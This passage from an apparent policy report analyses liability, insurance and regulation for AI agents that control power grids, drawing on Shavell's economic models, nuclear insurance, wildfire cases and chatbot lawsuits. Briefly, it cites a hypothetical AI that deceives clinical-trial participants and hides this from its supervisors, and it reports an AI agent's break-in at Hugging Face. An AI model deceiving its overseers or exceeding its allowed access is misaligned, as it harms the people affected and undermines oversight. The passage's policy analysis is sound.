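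Liability can save administrative costs because it requires fewer investigations than regulation, but lawsuits are expensive. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, notes that regulators usually check companies whether or not anyone has suffered harm, while courts examine a company only after an accident. At an annual probability of 3.2%, an accident happens about once in 30 years. However, estimates that Shavell cites suggest that the liability system costs a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. The ratio would probably be even higher for thousands of small blackout claims.

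These considerations favour using both liability and regulation for infrastructure agents. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, reaches the same conclusion about risky activities in general, because regulators know too little and liability is too easy to escape for either to be enough alone.

Suppose a regulator requires every distributor to spend at least €1.5 million on safety. The company that would have spent €0.58 million now spends the minimum, which reduces its accident probability to 4%. Another distributor serves a large city, where an accident would do €400 million of harm. If it also expects to pay a quarter of the harm, liability leads it to spend €2.16 million. It would spend only €1.5 million if meeting the minimum protected it from liability.

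## Insurance and losses too large for the responsible firm to pay

A company may expect to pay for only part of the harm it causes, either because some victims will not sue or because it would run out of money. Economists call a company judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) showed that such a company acts as if its liability could never exceed its assets. For example, a company with $30,000 in assets loses the same amount whether the court awards $30,000 or $100,000.

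### Safety spending by a firm that can go bankrupt

In the accident model, a company with assets of €20 million can lose no more than that, although an accident does €100 million of harm. Under strict liability, it therefore minimises its safety spending of x million euros plus its reduced expected liability:

x + 2/(1 + x)

The minimum comes where (1 + x)² = 2. The company therefore spends about €0.41 million instead of €2.16 million, and the probability of an accident rises from about 3.2% to 7.1%.

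The company also uses agents too readily. Safety spending and expected liability together cost it €1.83 million a year, so it will run an agent that earns €3 million, even though the expected harm is about €7.1 million.

Negligence works better here, because a company that takes proper care owes nothing. If the court's standard requires spending €2.16 million on precautions, a company with €20 million still prefers to be careless, which costs it only €1.83 million. A company with €25 million faces the same cost either way, and any richer company meets the standard. Under strict liability, a company would spend that much only if it had the full €100 million. This supports using negligence where defendants are small, provided that the court can see the precautions that matter.

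In the supply chain of a grid agent, the integrator is the most likely to be judgment-proof. A large distributor or bank could pay for the losses in the two invented cases, but could hardly pay for a national blackout. The biggest developers have far more money, but a fault in one model could lead to claims from many places at once. Wealthy companies can also limit their potential losses by putting a risky business into a subsidiary with few assets.

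Shavell discusses, as one remedy, making other parties liable if they can influence the company. Joint and several liability has this effect. A distributor that may have to pay a bankrupt integrator's share has good reason to ask about the integrator's assets and insurance before buying the agent.

### When insurance restores the incentive

Insurance replaces a rare bill the company could not pay with a yearly premium it can pay. If the insurer covers the whole €100 million and can see the company's safety spending, x, a fair premium is 10/(1 + x) million euros. The company then minimises the same sum as society. If the insurer cannot see the spending, it has to charge the same premium however careful the company is.

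| Company with €20 million of assets | Safety spending | Probability of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | €0.41 million | 7.1% |
| Full insurance, premium follows safety | €2.16 million | 3.2% |
| Full insurance, premium ignores safety | Nothing | 10% |

Insurance of the last kind is worse for safety than no insurance, because an uninsured company risks its own €20 million. A deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder pays, would help, but even a €20 million deductible would bring safety spending back only to about €0.41 million.

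Shavell expects insurers to monitor safety devices well, because they can inspect them cheaply, but to monitor behaviour poorly, such as how thoroughly a utility trains nuclear plant operators. With a grid agent, an insurer could check that separate software blocks dangerous commands, but would find it much harder to tell whether the night supervisor reads the agent's plans.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists other tools insurers have, such as monitoring policyholders, making cover depend on safety practices, and refusing claims from those who break the terms. Insurers have also failed to reduce risk, by undercharging to win customers or by encouraging box-ticking that protects against lawsuits without making anyone safer. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, thinks insurance is most useful against catastrophes that harm outsiders, because customers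 do not punish a company for those as they do for a bad product.

A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy full insurance voluntarily. The premium and the safety spending for the right level of care would cost it €5.32 million a year, compared with €1.83 million without insurance. The law would have to require the insurance, as some pending bills would.

The law could instead require companies to hold a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that this may work better than compulsory insurance when insurers cannot observe how careful a company is, because it does not weaken the incentives of companies that meet the requirement. However, it shuts out companies that could pay for the expected harm but not the worst case. Requiring every integrator to hold €100 million in assets would probably leave the market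 to a few large suppliers.

### What insurers excluded in 2026

Ordinary business policies did not mention AI until recently, so they may cover harm from an agent by default. Insurers call this "silent" cover and dislike it because they never priced it.

In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. According to Verisk's description in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), CG 40 47 excludes injury, property damage and certain publishing harms from a general liability policy, while CG 40 48 excludes only the publishing harms. CG 35 08 excludes injury and damage from cover for a company's products and completed work. In the blackout case, CG 40 47 could leave the distributor without cover for the patient's death, and CG 35 08 could do the same to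 the integrator.

CG 40 47 applies to harm "arising out of" generative AI. According to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026), the form defines generative AI as a machine-learning system or model that can create content or responses, including text and code. An agent built on a language model easily fits that definition. The distributor could still argue that the harm arose out of an old map, but the words "arising out of" are broad.

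Some exclusions are much broader. *AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), a presentation to London underwriters, includes an "absolute" exclusion for claims based on "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". The exclusion also applies to claims over inadequate AI policies and training. The American insurer Berkley offers a similar exclusion for directors' liability policies, among others. If a company with such a policy sued a director for poor oversight of its AI agent, the director's liability insurance might not cover the claim.

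Some older gaps in insurance for infrastructure failures apply whether or not AI is involved. CG 22 50, a standard American endorsement for utilities, removes liability cover for harm caused by a failure to supply enough electricity, unless sudden damage to the utility's equipment caused the failure. The agent opened a working switch, so an insurer could refuse to cover the family's claim on this ground alone. The distributor might answer that its damaged transformers prolonged the outage. Cyber policies commonly exclude failures of power or telecommunications networks outside the policyholder's control, so a policy with this exclusion would not cover the factories' €6 million loss.

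It is unclear how widely insurers use the new AI exclusions. In July, the Verisk executive who helped write them could not tell Insurance Journal how many companies had adopted them. The head of the insurance broker Marsh warned in October that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). The warning seems reasonable, although brokers have an interest in selling cover.

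### What the new policies cover

Other insurers sell cover written for AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to compare 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 policies and exclusions. Among the new products, Armilla's liability cover reached $25 million in January 2026, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers $50 million to companies that pass its audit. Since 2018, the reinsurer Munich Re has backed suppliers' guarantees that a model will perform as promised.

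These limits would be enough for the €8.3 million blackout, if the policy terms covered it, but not for the €100 million accident in the model. The bank's €90 million is mostly its own trading loss, which liability insurance does not cover. Leung and colleagues also warn that they recorded what insurers advertise, not what the contracts would pay.

There is no good public evidence that premiums for AI insurance reflect safety. Leung and colleagues found no published claims record for any of the new AI insurance policies. They also report a companion study that compared the available coverage with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents. Seven products covered gradual decline in a model's performance, for which the study found no incidents, while only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. The study concerns what insurers cover rather than what they charge, but it suggests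 that they are not yet following the evidence closely.

Hopkins suggests that insurers ask applicants who checks the AI's output, what qualifications those people have, what training users receive and how contracts divide the risk. A company can answer most of these questions with documents, so premiums based on the answers may favour the precautions that are already the most visible. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends basing prices partly on tests of the agent itself, much as cyber insurers use simulated attacks. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) tries to fill a remaining gap by linking an agent's observed behaviour to the losses an insurer would have to cover.

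Past claims may never be as useful for insuring agents as they are for insuring cars. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the length of the tasks that agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, which would mean an eightfold increase during a one-year policy. An insurer would therefore need a term requiring the insured company to report any change of model, or it could be covering a different agent from the one it priced.

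Insurers also risk attracting riskier customers. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance industry think tank, found signs that companies that use generative AI heavily, or have already had serious incidents, are more interested in cover. If insurers cannot tell them apart from careful companies, premiums rise and the careful companies leave.

### One fault and many claims

Insurance depends on accidents happening at different times, so that many premiums pay for a few losses. AI agents threaten this because a fault in one widely used model could cause many accidents at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* finds that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments.

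If an insurer covers 20 distributors, each with a 3.2% yearly chance of a €100 million accident, its expected claims are €64 million a year. With €500 million, it can pay for five accidents in one year. When the accidents are independent, the chance of six or more is about 1 in 35,000. If all 20 accidents instead come from one fault in a shared model, expected claims and the premium that is fair on average stay the same, but the insurer has a 3.2% chance each year of owing €2 billion and failing.

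A fault in an AI model can affect many policyholders at once, as a hurricane can. Insurers have long records of hurricanes and can see where they land, but they have no comparable way to track model faults. Leung and colleagues point out that a developer can introduce a fault in an update, exposing every company that uses the model at the same time. They found no public product that covers this risk across many policyholders.

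Even a single integrator's policy can be hard to apply. If the integrator's agent fails at 20 distributors and causes €5 million of harm at each, the payout depends on whether the contract treats the failures as one claim or 20. With a €1 million deductible and a limit of €25 million per claim, the insurer pays €25 million for one claim and €80 million for 20, unless a yearly limit reduces the total. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan expect it to be difficult to decide how many claims there are when an AI tool repeats an error.

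Leung and colleagues compare six ways to deal with correlated losses. Companies can use a second model supplier, which costs money but makes losses less correlated, as long as the second supplier could take over. Developers can promise to cover certain claims, though they will not accept unlimited liability for every use. Industries can form their own insurance pools, and reinsurers can pool risks on a larger scale. Investors could buy catastrophe bonds, which pay out after a defined event, but there is no agreed definition of that event for AI. The last option is a government guarantee. Leung and colleagues expect private contracts to come first and government help last, since no AI disaster has yet forced governments to act.

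### The American nuclear scheme

Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s. Private insurers could not cover the worst accident, and suppliers did not want to build reactors without protection. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which it extended in 2024 to the end of 2065.

1. Liability leads to the operator's cover. The cover protects anyone who is liable for the accident, including suppliers, so victims can look to one fund. In a serious accident, operators have to give up several defences, and victims need not prove carelessness.
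2. Each large plant must carry $500 million of private insurance, the level since January 2024.
3. If the damage is greater, every reactor operator in the country contributes, whoever had the accident. The contribution is up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a possible 5% surcharge, and at most about $25 million a year.
4. Liability stops when this money runs out. With about 95 reactors, the total is roughly $16 billion. Congress has promised to consider further compensation but does not have to provide it.

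An accident that did $5 billion of damage would use up the $500 million of insurance, and the operators would owe the remaining $4.5 billion, or about $47 million per reactor, payable over two years. No accident has yet required these contributions. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

Critics call the cap a subsidy because operators do not pay for harm above it. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that compensation and decontamination after the Fukushima accident would cost about ¥13.5 trillion, roughly seven times the American cap. Defenders answer that such accidents are so rare that the subsidy is small. The Congressional Budget Office estimated it at about $600,000 per reactor a year in 2008, while the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated it at about $22 million in 1990. Much of the difference comes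 from assumptions about very rare disasters.

The cap is a subsidy in the economic sense, but removing it would not make an operator cover every loss, because a utility worth $5 billion cannot pay $100 billion. The shared payments give victims access to more money than most single operators could raise.

The European scheme is smaller. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes three layers under the Paris Convention: at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the state and €300 million from the member countries together.

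### Would it work for agents?

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) considers nuclear energy the closest parallel to advanced AI among the industries it examines. Parts of the nuclear scheme would transfer fairly well. Sending all claims to the distributor would spare the ventilator patient's family from working out whether the map, the agent or the model was at fault. But it would also protect the integrator and the developer, who control many of the useful precautions, unless the distributor could recover money from them.

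The shared payments used by nuclear operators are harder to copy for grid agents. Reactors are few, licensed and easy to count, unlike grid agents. More importantly, an accident at one reactor normally leaves the other operators able to pay. If a model fault strikes 20 distributors on the same day, the firms that should contribute also have losses of their own. A pool would need members who use different models, or public money to back it.

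Deciding which accidents count would also be difficult. A release of radiation is fairly easy to recognise. But if an AI agent had been one of the many causes of Spain's blackout, companies could have argued for years about whether the blackout was an AI accident.

Trout favours a narrower arrangement that would require a few major developers to buy catastrophe cover from one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual they owned together. The members would have reason to watch each other, since each would pay for the others' disasters. Trout would not let a developer insure itself through a company it owns alone. Trout's arrangement seems a better fit than a pool of all operators, though a mutual with only a handful of members could not absorb a very large loss without help.

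### Punitive damages for accidents that could have been worse

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, objects to copying the Price-Anderson Act because regulators know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. He wants developers to bear the risk of catastrophe themselves instead. Because a court cannot collect from a developer bankrupted by a catastrophe, he proposes punitive damages in earlier, smaller cases that reveal the danger.

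In his example, an AI system deceives people into joining a clinical trial and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each participant also receives $20 million in punitive damages.

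The same method could apply to a blackout. If the agent's fault had a 0.1% chance of bringing down a national grid at a cost of €20 billion, the damages would rise by €20 million. The increase would apply only if the case revealed such a fault. An agent that can reach only one district's switches may do serious harm there without posing any national risk.

The size of the award also depends on how likely the smaller accident was. If the clinical trial system had only a 10% chance of causing a visible accident before any catastrophe, an award of $2 billion would cost the developer $200 million on average, a tenth of the expected harm. To make up the difference, the court would have to award $20 billion, which might be more than the developer could pay.

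American law is a serious obstacle to Weil's use of punitive damages. Courts normally require malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional. In Weil's example, the ratio is 200 to 1. He replies that punitive damages are meant to make up for compensation that deters too little, and that state courts or legislatures could drop the malice requirement. However, states cannot change the constitutional limit. Many European courts do not award punitive damages at all.

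Another objection is that no jury can estimate the chance of a catastrophe that did not happen. Weil accepts that this is hard, but says every policy for reducing AI risk relies on such an estimate, and a jury at least knows how a particular system failed. That is true, but a $2 billion judgment based on a wrong estimate is harder to reverse than a regulator's rule.

The proposal also depends on smaller accidents happening first, and Weil concedes that it works badly if they are unlikely. Developers might even learn to prevent the smaller accidents without reducing the larger danger. *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* answers this objection by proposing the highest damages where the steps that prevent the small harm would also reduce the large one. A distributor would therefore benefit from adding an independent check on every command, which prevents both harms, but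 not from merely restoring power faster after each mistake.

Critics also fear that heavy liability would slow innovation. Weil answers that liability discourages only projects whose risks exceed their benefits, and that governments can subsidise useful research directly.

Because some developers have too few assets to pay large damages, Weil would require liability insurance in amounts that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer without this insurance or enough capital could not release the model. But Verisk's January 2026 changes included an optional exclusion for punitive damages, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2025), and some American states forbid insuring them. An insurer that excludes these damages would have no reason to charge for the risk that Weil wants developers to pay for, so a law based on his proposal would also have to require cover for punitive damages.

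## What happened in other industries when liability rose or fell

AI agents have not run infrastructure long enough to show whether companies respond to liability as theory predicts. Economists have tested similar predictions for chemical plants, hospitals, small aircraft and medical devices, usually by comparing organizations whose liability changed with similar ones whose liability did not.

### Polluters with better-protected parents

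In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the US Supreme Court made it harder to force a parent company to pay for cleaning up its subsidiary's toxic site. Some regional appeals courts had held parents liable if they controlled the subsidiary or merely had the power to. The Supreme Court limited liability to parents that had run the polluting facility themselves or abused the corporate form. Courts in other regions already used a narrow rule, so the decision changed much less there.

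In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) compared plants in the two groups of regions from 1994 to 2003. In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parent companies had gained liability protection increased their toxic releases into the ground by 5% to 9% relative to the others. Plants without a parent company showed no such increase, so a regional cause such as the local economy is unlikely to explain the increase.

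The plants became 15% to 17% less likely to change their equipment or production processes to prevent pollution, but they did not produce more or hire more people. They also did not cut back on operating practices such as better record keeping, which suggests that the loss of liability mainly reduced the more expensive precautions.

The effect was concentrated in subsidiaries with weak finances. This fits the theory of judgment-proof companies, because a parent's liability matters only when its subsidiary cannot pay. Akey and Appel measured pounds of chemicals emitted rather than illness, and they relied on figures the plants reported themselves, although audits suggest that the errors are small.

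### Births after changes in malpractice law

Studies of doctors' liability agree less. Currie and MacLeod (2008), in *First Do No Harm?*, used American birth records from 1989 to 2001 to study two common reforms. One caps damages for pain and suffering, which reduces what a negligent doctor may owe. The other limits joint and several liability, so a doctor can owe the whole award only if at least half the fault was their own.

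Caps on damages increased Caesarean sections by about 5% and preventable complications by 6%. Limits on joint and several liability reduced Caesarean sections by about 7% and preventable complications by about 13%. Neither reform affected complications that doctors can rarely prevent, such as breech births, which supports the view that doctors had changed how careful they were. Neither had a measurable effect on babies' health scores at birth.

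Doctors responded to changes in liability even though insurance pays almost all their damages and their premiums don't depend on their own records. Currie and MacLeod suggest that doctors fear the lawsuit itself, including the lost time and an entry in a national database that hospitals can search. An insured grid company might likewise respond to the publicity of a trial.

Later work disputes the result for Caesareans. *Do tort reforms impact the incidence of birth by cesarean section?* (2017) traces it to an unstated assumption about births with no recorded method of delivery. For the 98.4% of births with a confirmed method, the effects were statistically insignificant. Cano-Urbina and Montanera (2018), in *The Differential Effects of Malpractice Reform*, found that caps had opposite effects on two groups of mothers, which an average can hide. Caps reduced Caesareans by 3% among mothers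 who started prenatal care on time but increased them by 5% among those who started late or had none.

The result for complications has held up somewhat better. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, also found more preventable harm in hospitals in states that had capped damages. But a review article, *Medical errors, medical negligence and defensive medicine*, quotes Mello and colleagues' conclusion that many studies find no significant link between higher liability risk and better care.

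The finding on joint and several liability counts against Nguyen and colleagues' proposal to apply that rule to careless users of generative AI, because it suggests that people take more care when what they owe depends on their own conduct. But the rule also protects victims when a defendant is bankrupt, which matters less with insured doctors than it would with a small integrator.

### Patients who cannot sue

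Doctors may also order tests mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Frakes and Gruber's *Defensive Medicine* (2019) studied this in the US military's health system. Active-duty personnel could not sue over negligent treatment at a military hospital, but their families could, and so could anyone the system sent to a civilian hospital.

NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) summarizes a working paper on a study that used records of nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013. The study compared active-duty patients with other patients, both at base hospitals, where active-duty patients could not sue, and at hospitals where they could. It also used the closure of some base hospitals, which moved active-duty patients to places where they could sue.

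Frakes and Gruber found that military patients who could not sue received about 5% less inpatient care and 22% less diagnostic testing, with no sign that they were more likely to die or return to hospital. They call their evidence on spending "suggestive". The setting is also unusual, because military doctors are more often salaried and their active-duty patients are healthier than most people.

The extra tests resemble the approvals and documents that a distributor might pay for because a court can see them. But the study doesn't show that every precaution liability encourages is wasteful. Diagnostic tests are easy to order and leave a record, and a doctor who is paid for them may profit from ordering more.

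### Pilots of old aircraft

Manufacturer liability can also make a product's users less careful, because they expect compensation. Since 1994, the General Aviation Revitalization Act has protected American manufacturers of small aircraft from most lawsuits over planes more than 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used this age limit to study how pilots and owners responded.

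A manufacturer can do little to change the design of a plane it sold 18 years earlier, so if accidents fall when the plane passes that age, the likely reason is that its owner or pilot has become more careful. In a 2008 draft, Helland and Tabarrok estimated that losing the right to sue reduced the probability of an accident by about 11%. Tabarrok's 2013 Marginal Revolution post, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*, gives the published estimate as about 13.6%.

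Owners retired more old planes and flew much less at night. The researchers checked for other precautions in accidents that investigators blamed entirely on the weather, since wearing a seat belt does not affect whether a storm brings a plane down. Pilots of planes without manufacturer liability were more likely to have worn seat belts and filed flight plans.

The evidence is weaker when the comparison is limited to planes aged 17 and 19, where the estimated fall was about 15% but not statistically significant. The study also cannot show whether manufacturers have made new planes less durable because they expect protection later. It therefore supports holding operators responsible for precautions that only they can take, but does not show that protecting manufacturers is safe in general.

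### New products and the suppliers behind them

Liability can encourage companies to invent safer products or make them abandon risky ones. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) found both effects among American manufacturers. At the average level of liability costs, liability increased the ratio of research spending to sales by 15%. Low and moderate costs were associated with more new products, and very high costs with fewer. The study compared companies at a single point in time, so other differences between them may explain part of the result.

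The best evidence of a chilling effect comes from medical implants. In 1990, Vitek, a leading manufacturer of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its products failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the plastic and could afford to pay. Large suppliers responded by withdrawing from the entire implant market, not just from jaw implants.

Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, measured how patenting changed after lawsuits over jaw and breast implants. In a 2019 draft, they report that implant patents fell by 36% relative to patents for other medical devices, even with jaw and breast implants excluded. Research by the implant makers' suppliers did not suffer noticeably, because implants were a small part of the suppliers' business. In 1998, Congress protected suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making an implant,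 and implant patenting recovered four to five years later.

The draft estimates that the missing devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, but does not subtract the injuries that riskier devices might have caused. It names AI as a field where the same thing could happen, because harm is hard to predict and many companies that build products on a shared input are small enough to go bankrupt. The developer of a general-purpose model could stop supplying integrators of grid agents if a few customers created most of its legal risk.

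Lawsuits against the manufacturers themselves had a milder effect. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. Major cases lasted about seven years on average, and while one was pending, defendants became about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new product in the same category. Applications recovered soon after the case ended, and the slowdown did not spread to other categories. Devices released during or after the litigation were also safer, with fewer reports of death or injury.

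Until 2019, the US regulator kept some reports of device failures in a database that the public could not search. The study also finds that public access to such reports substantially affected how likely lawsuits were. Public reports of AI incidents could have the same effect, which gives companies a reason to resist them and victims a reason to want them.

### California's wildfires

California is the closest comparison for a grid agent because power lines have started some of the state's most destructive fires. The state constitution requires compensation when government damages private property for public use, and the courts apply this rule to private utilities. A utility must therefore pay for property its equipment burns, even if it was careful.

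Courts have justified this by saying that utilities can spread the cost across their customers. But the state's Public Utilities Commission allows that only if the utility acted prudently. In 2017, for example, the commission refused to let San Diego Gas & Electric charge customers $379 million for fires from 2007.

Strict liability did not stop the utility PG&E from neglecting its lines. In November 2018, a worn hook broke on a nearly century-old transmission tower and started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, expecting more than $30 billion in liabilities from this and earlier fires. It later pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter.

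PG&E settled the fire claims for about $25.5 billion. Individual victims were to get $13.5 billion of this, half in PG&E shares. By 2024, the victims' trust was paying only about 70% of each approved claim, so even one of the country's largest utilities was partly judgment-proof.

In July 2019, California created a wildfire fund of about $21 billion, half from the utilities' shareholders and half from a charge on customers' bills. The fund helps a utility pay claims above $1 billion a year. A utility that acted imprudently must repay the fund, but a valid safety certificate caps the amount. In 2022, the state auditor criticised the office that issues these certificates for approving utilities' safety plans despite serious deficiencies.

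Spending on prevention rose sharply. From 2019 to 2023, the commission let the three largest utilities collect $27 billion from customers for wildfire prevention and insurance. The 2019 law barred them from earning a shareholder return on the first $5 billion of safety investment, which weakened the usual incentive to choose the most expensive equipment.

The utilities also cut off power more often in dry, windy weather. In one shutoff in October 2019, PG&E disconnected more than 700,000 customer accounts, leaving about two million people without electricity. Shutoffs prevent fires but shift losses to households and businesses. In *Gantner v. PG&E* (2023), customers sought $2.5 billion, arguing that poor maintenance had made the 2019 shutoffs necessary. The California Supreme Court held that state law barred the claim because the suit would interfere with the commission's supervision. The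 commission penalised PG&E $106 million for how it handled the shutoffs, but counted $86 million in bill credits towards that sum.

Since 2021, PG&E has also set equipment on high-risk lines to cut the power within a tenth of a second of detecting a fault. The company reported that this reduced fires from those lines by about two thirds in 2022, but it caused more than 2,000 unplanned outages that year. A distributor that pays for every fire but for hardly any outages would likewise have good reason to configure an AI agent to open switches too readily.

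The fund soon came under pressure. In January 2025, the Eaton Fire near Los Angeles killed 19 people, and investigators examined whether equipment belonging to Southern California Edison had started it. In September 2025, the legislature agreed to add $18 billion to the fund, with shareholders and customers again each paying half.

California's experience does not isolate the effect of liability on prevention spending. The courts' liability rule predated the Camp Fire, and spending rose when bankruptcy, criminal charges, new regulation and severe fire seasons all came within a few years. California's experience does show that a company can respond to liability by shifting harm to people who cannot claim compensation for it.

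### What companies say drives their security spending

Regulation can also raise security spending. In a 2024 survey of 1,350 organisations in the sectors that NIS2 covers, the EU agency ENISA found that security accounted for 9% of IT spending, up 1.9 percentage points from 2022. In its 2025 survey, about 70% of organisations named regulatory compliance as a main reason for investing in security.

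These surveys are weaker evidence than the studies of plants and aircraft, because companies described their own motives and ENISA had no comparison group of companies the law didn't cover. Many countries had also not yet put NIS2 into national law. The surveys show that rules can make money available for security, but not that the money prevents incidents.

### Chatbot companies after the lawsuits

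AI companies have changed their products soon after lawsuits. The cases in the table concern teenagers whom chatbots allegedly harmed. Several of the teenagers had died by suicide.

| Lawsuit | What the company did |
|---|---|
| October 2024: a mother sues Character.AI in Florida | The same week, it announces pop-up links to a suicide helpline and new limits for minors |
| December 2024: two families sue Character.AI in Texas | The same week, it announces a separate model for teenagers and plans for parental controls |
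| August 2025: the parents of Adam Raine sue OpenAI in California | A week later, OpenAI says parental controls will arrive within a month, and it launches them on 29 September |
| September 2025: more families sue Character.AI | In October, it announces that it will end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November |

The timing suggests that lawsuits may have influenced the companies, but they were also under other pressure. The day before the Raine family sued, 44 attorneys general warned AI companies about harm to children. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from several chatbot companies, and parents testified in the Senate. California passed a law on companion chatbots in October. When Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chats for minors, it mentioned news reports and questions from regulators.

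A company may also have planned a feature before the lawsuit and announced it early. To isolate the effect of liability, a researcher would need a comparison group of similar companies that received the same publicity but could not be sued, much as Frakes and Gruber used patients who could not sue. Even then, the introduction of a new parental control would not show that fewer teenagers came to harm.

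By August 2026, OpenAI faced a dozen lawsuits over ChatGPT, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. Law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that negligence law could push AI companies towards stronger testing, as it had in computer security. His argument is plausible, but chatbot changes such as warnings and age limits are weak evidence for infrastructure, because they are much easier to add than a reliable check on every switching command.

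### What carries over to infrastructure agents

The pollution study probably applies best to the companies that make and run agents. A corporate group that put its agent business into a subsidiary with few assets would create much the same conditions as in the study, and would probably spend less on expensive precautions such as independent checks and realistic tests. The size of the effect may differ, because the plants released chemicals every year while an agent may cause a blackout once in decades.

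AI developers could plausibly react to liability as DuPont did in the implant study, because they also sell a general-purpose input and probably earn only a small share of their revenue from grid control. However, a developer that has published its model's weights cannot take them back, so integrators could keep using that model even if the developer refused to supply updates.

The aviation result applies to the distributor, which controls the map, the agent's permissions and the supervisors, but not to the ventilator patient, who cannot make the agent safer by being careful. The result also depended on the manufacturer no longer being able to change the design. An AI developer can change its model at any time, so protecting it from liability could make the developer less careful as well as making the distributor more careful.

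The medical percentages do not apply to grid companies, because doctors treat thousands of patients and are mostly well insured, whereas a distributor may face one enormous claim. Two of the medical findings still seem relevant. Doctors responded to how liability was divided as well as to how much there was, and some of the care they added was testing with no measurable benefit.

None of the statistical studies measured rare disasters, which are the main danger in electricity and payments. California's fires are the only case here with losses on that scale. PG&E did not replace the worn hook that caused the Camp Fire, even though it already faced strict liability for property damage, negligence claims for deaths, and a regulator that could refuse to let it pass the cost on to customers.

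## Proposals to put more liability on developers, or to limit it

In autumn 2026, the White House wanted to rely on the threat of lawsuits instead of new safety rules for AI. Stanciuc reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that creators should be "liable for what they build and generate". According to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026), Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, think existing liability law would work better than new rules. President Trump has also said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand.

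This position assumes that existing law already holds developers liable. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland it was unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the law professor Paul Ohm said that reports on the Hugging Face break-in would read like a criminal indictment if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent" throughout. But *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Leonard Bailey, who once led a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, would not use today's main hacking law for such cases because it requires intent. Ohm believes state tort law can adapt. He also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

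The administration's argument is stronger for ordinary accidents. The ventilator patient's family can already sue the integrator and the distributor, but they have to prove a defect or carelessness. The factories mostly have no claim.

### Strict liability for the developer

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. It would make developers liable for harm caused by their agents even if they took reasonable care, Stanciuc reports. It would also make it easier for third parties to sue, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The patient's family is a third party because it has no contract with the developer. The act is still a discussion draft, and Trahan has not yet introduced it as a bill.

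The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, wrote the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, as a template for state legislatures. The act would declare developing and releasing frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity. American courts already treat blasting this way, so a company that blasts rock pays for a neighbour's cracked wall however careful it was. In its summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the institute argues that frontier AI stays dangerous even with safeguards, and that victims cannot prove carelessness when the developer holds the evidence.

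The ARCH Act covers only catastrophes, which it defines as:

- at least 100 deaths;
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people;
- more than $1 billion of property damage;
- a significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

The act adds up the deaths that one developer's models cause over 12 months, so a hundred accidents with one death each would reach the threshold of 100. The first victim's family could not know when it sued whether the total would get that high.

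Only a company that has carried out a training run of more than 10^26 computing operations can be liable under the act. The template applies this threshold to the company rather than to each model, so such a company could also be liable for its smaller frontier models. A company that has never passed the threshold would not be liable, even if it built an equally dangerous model.

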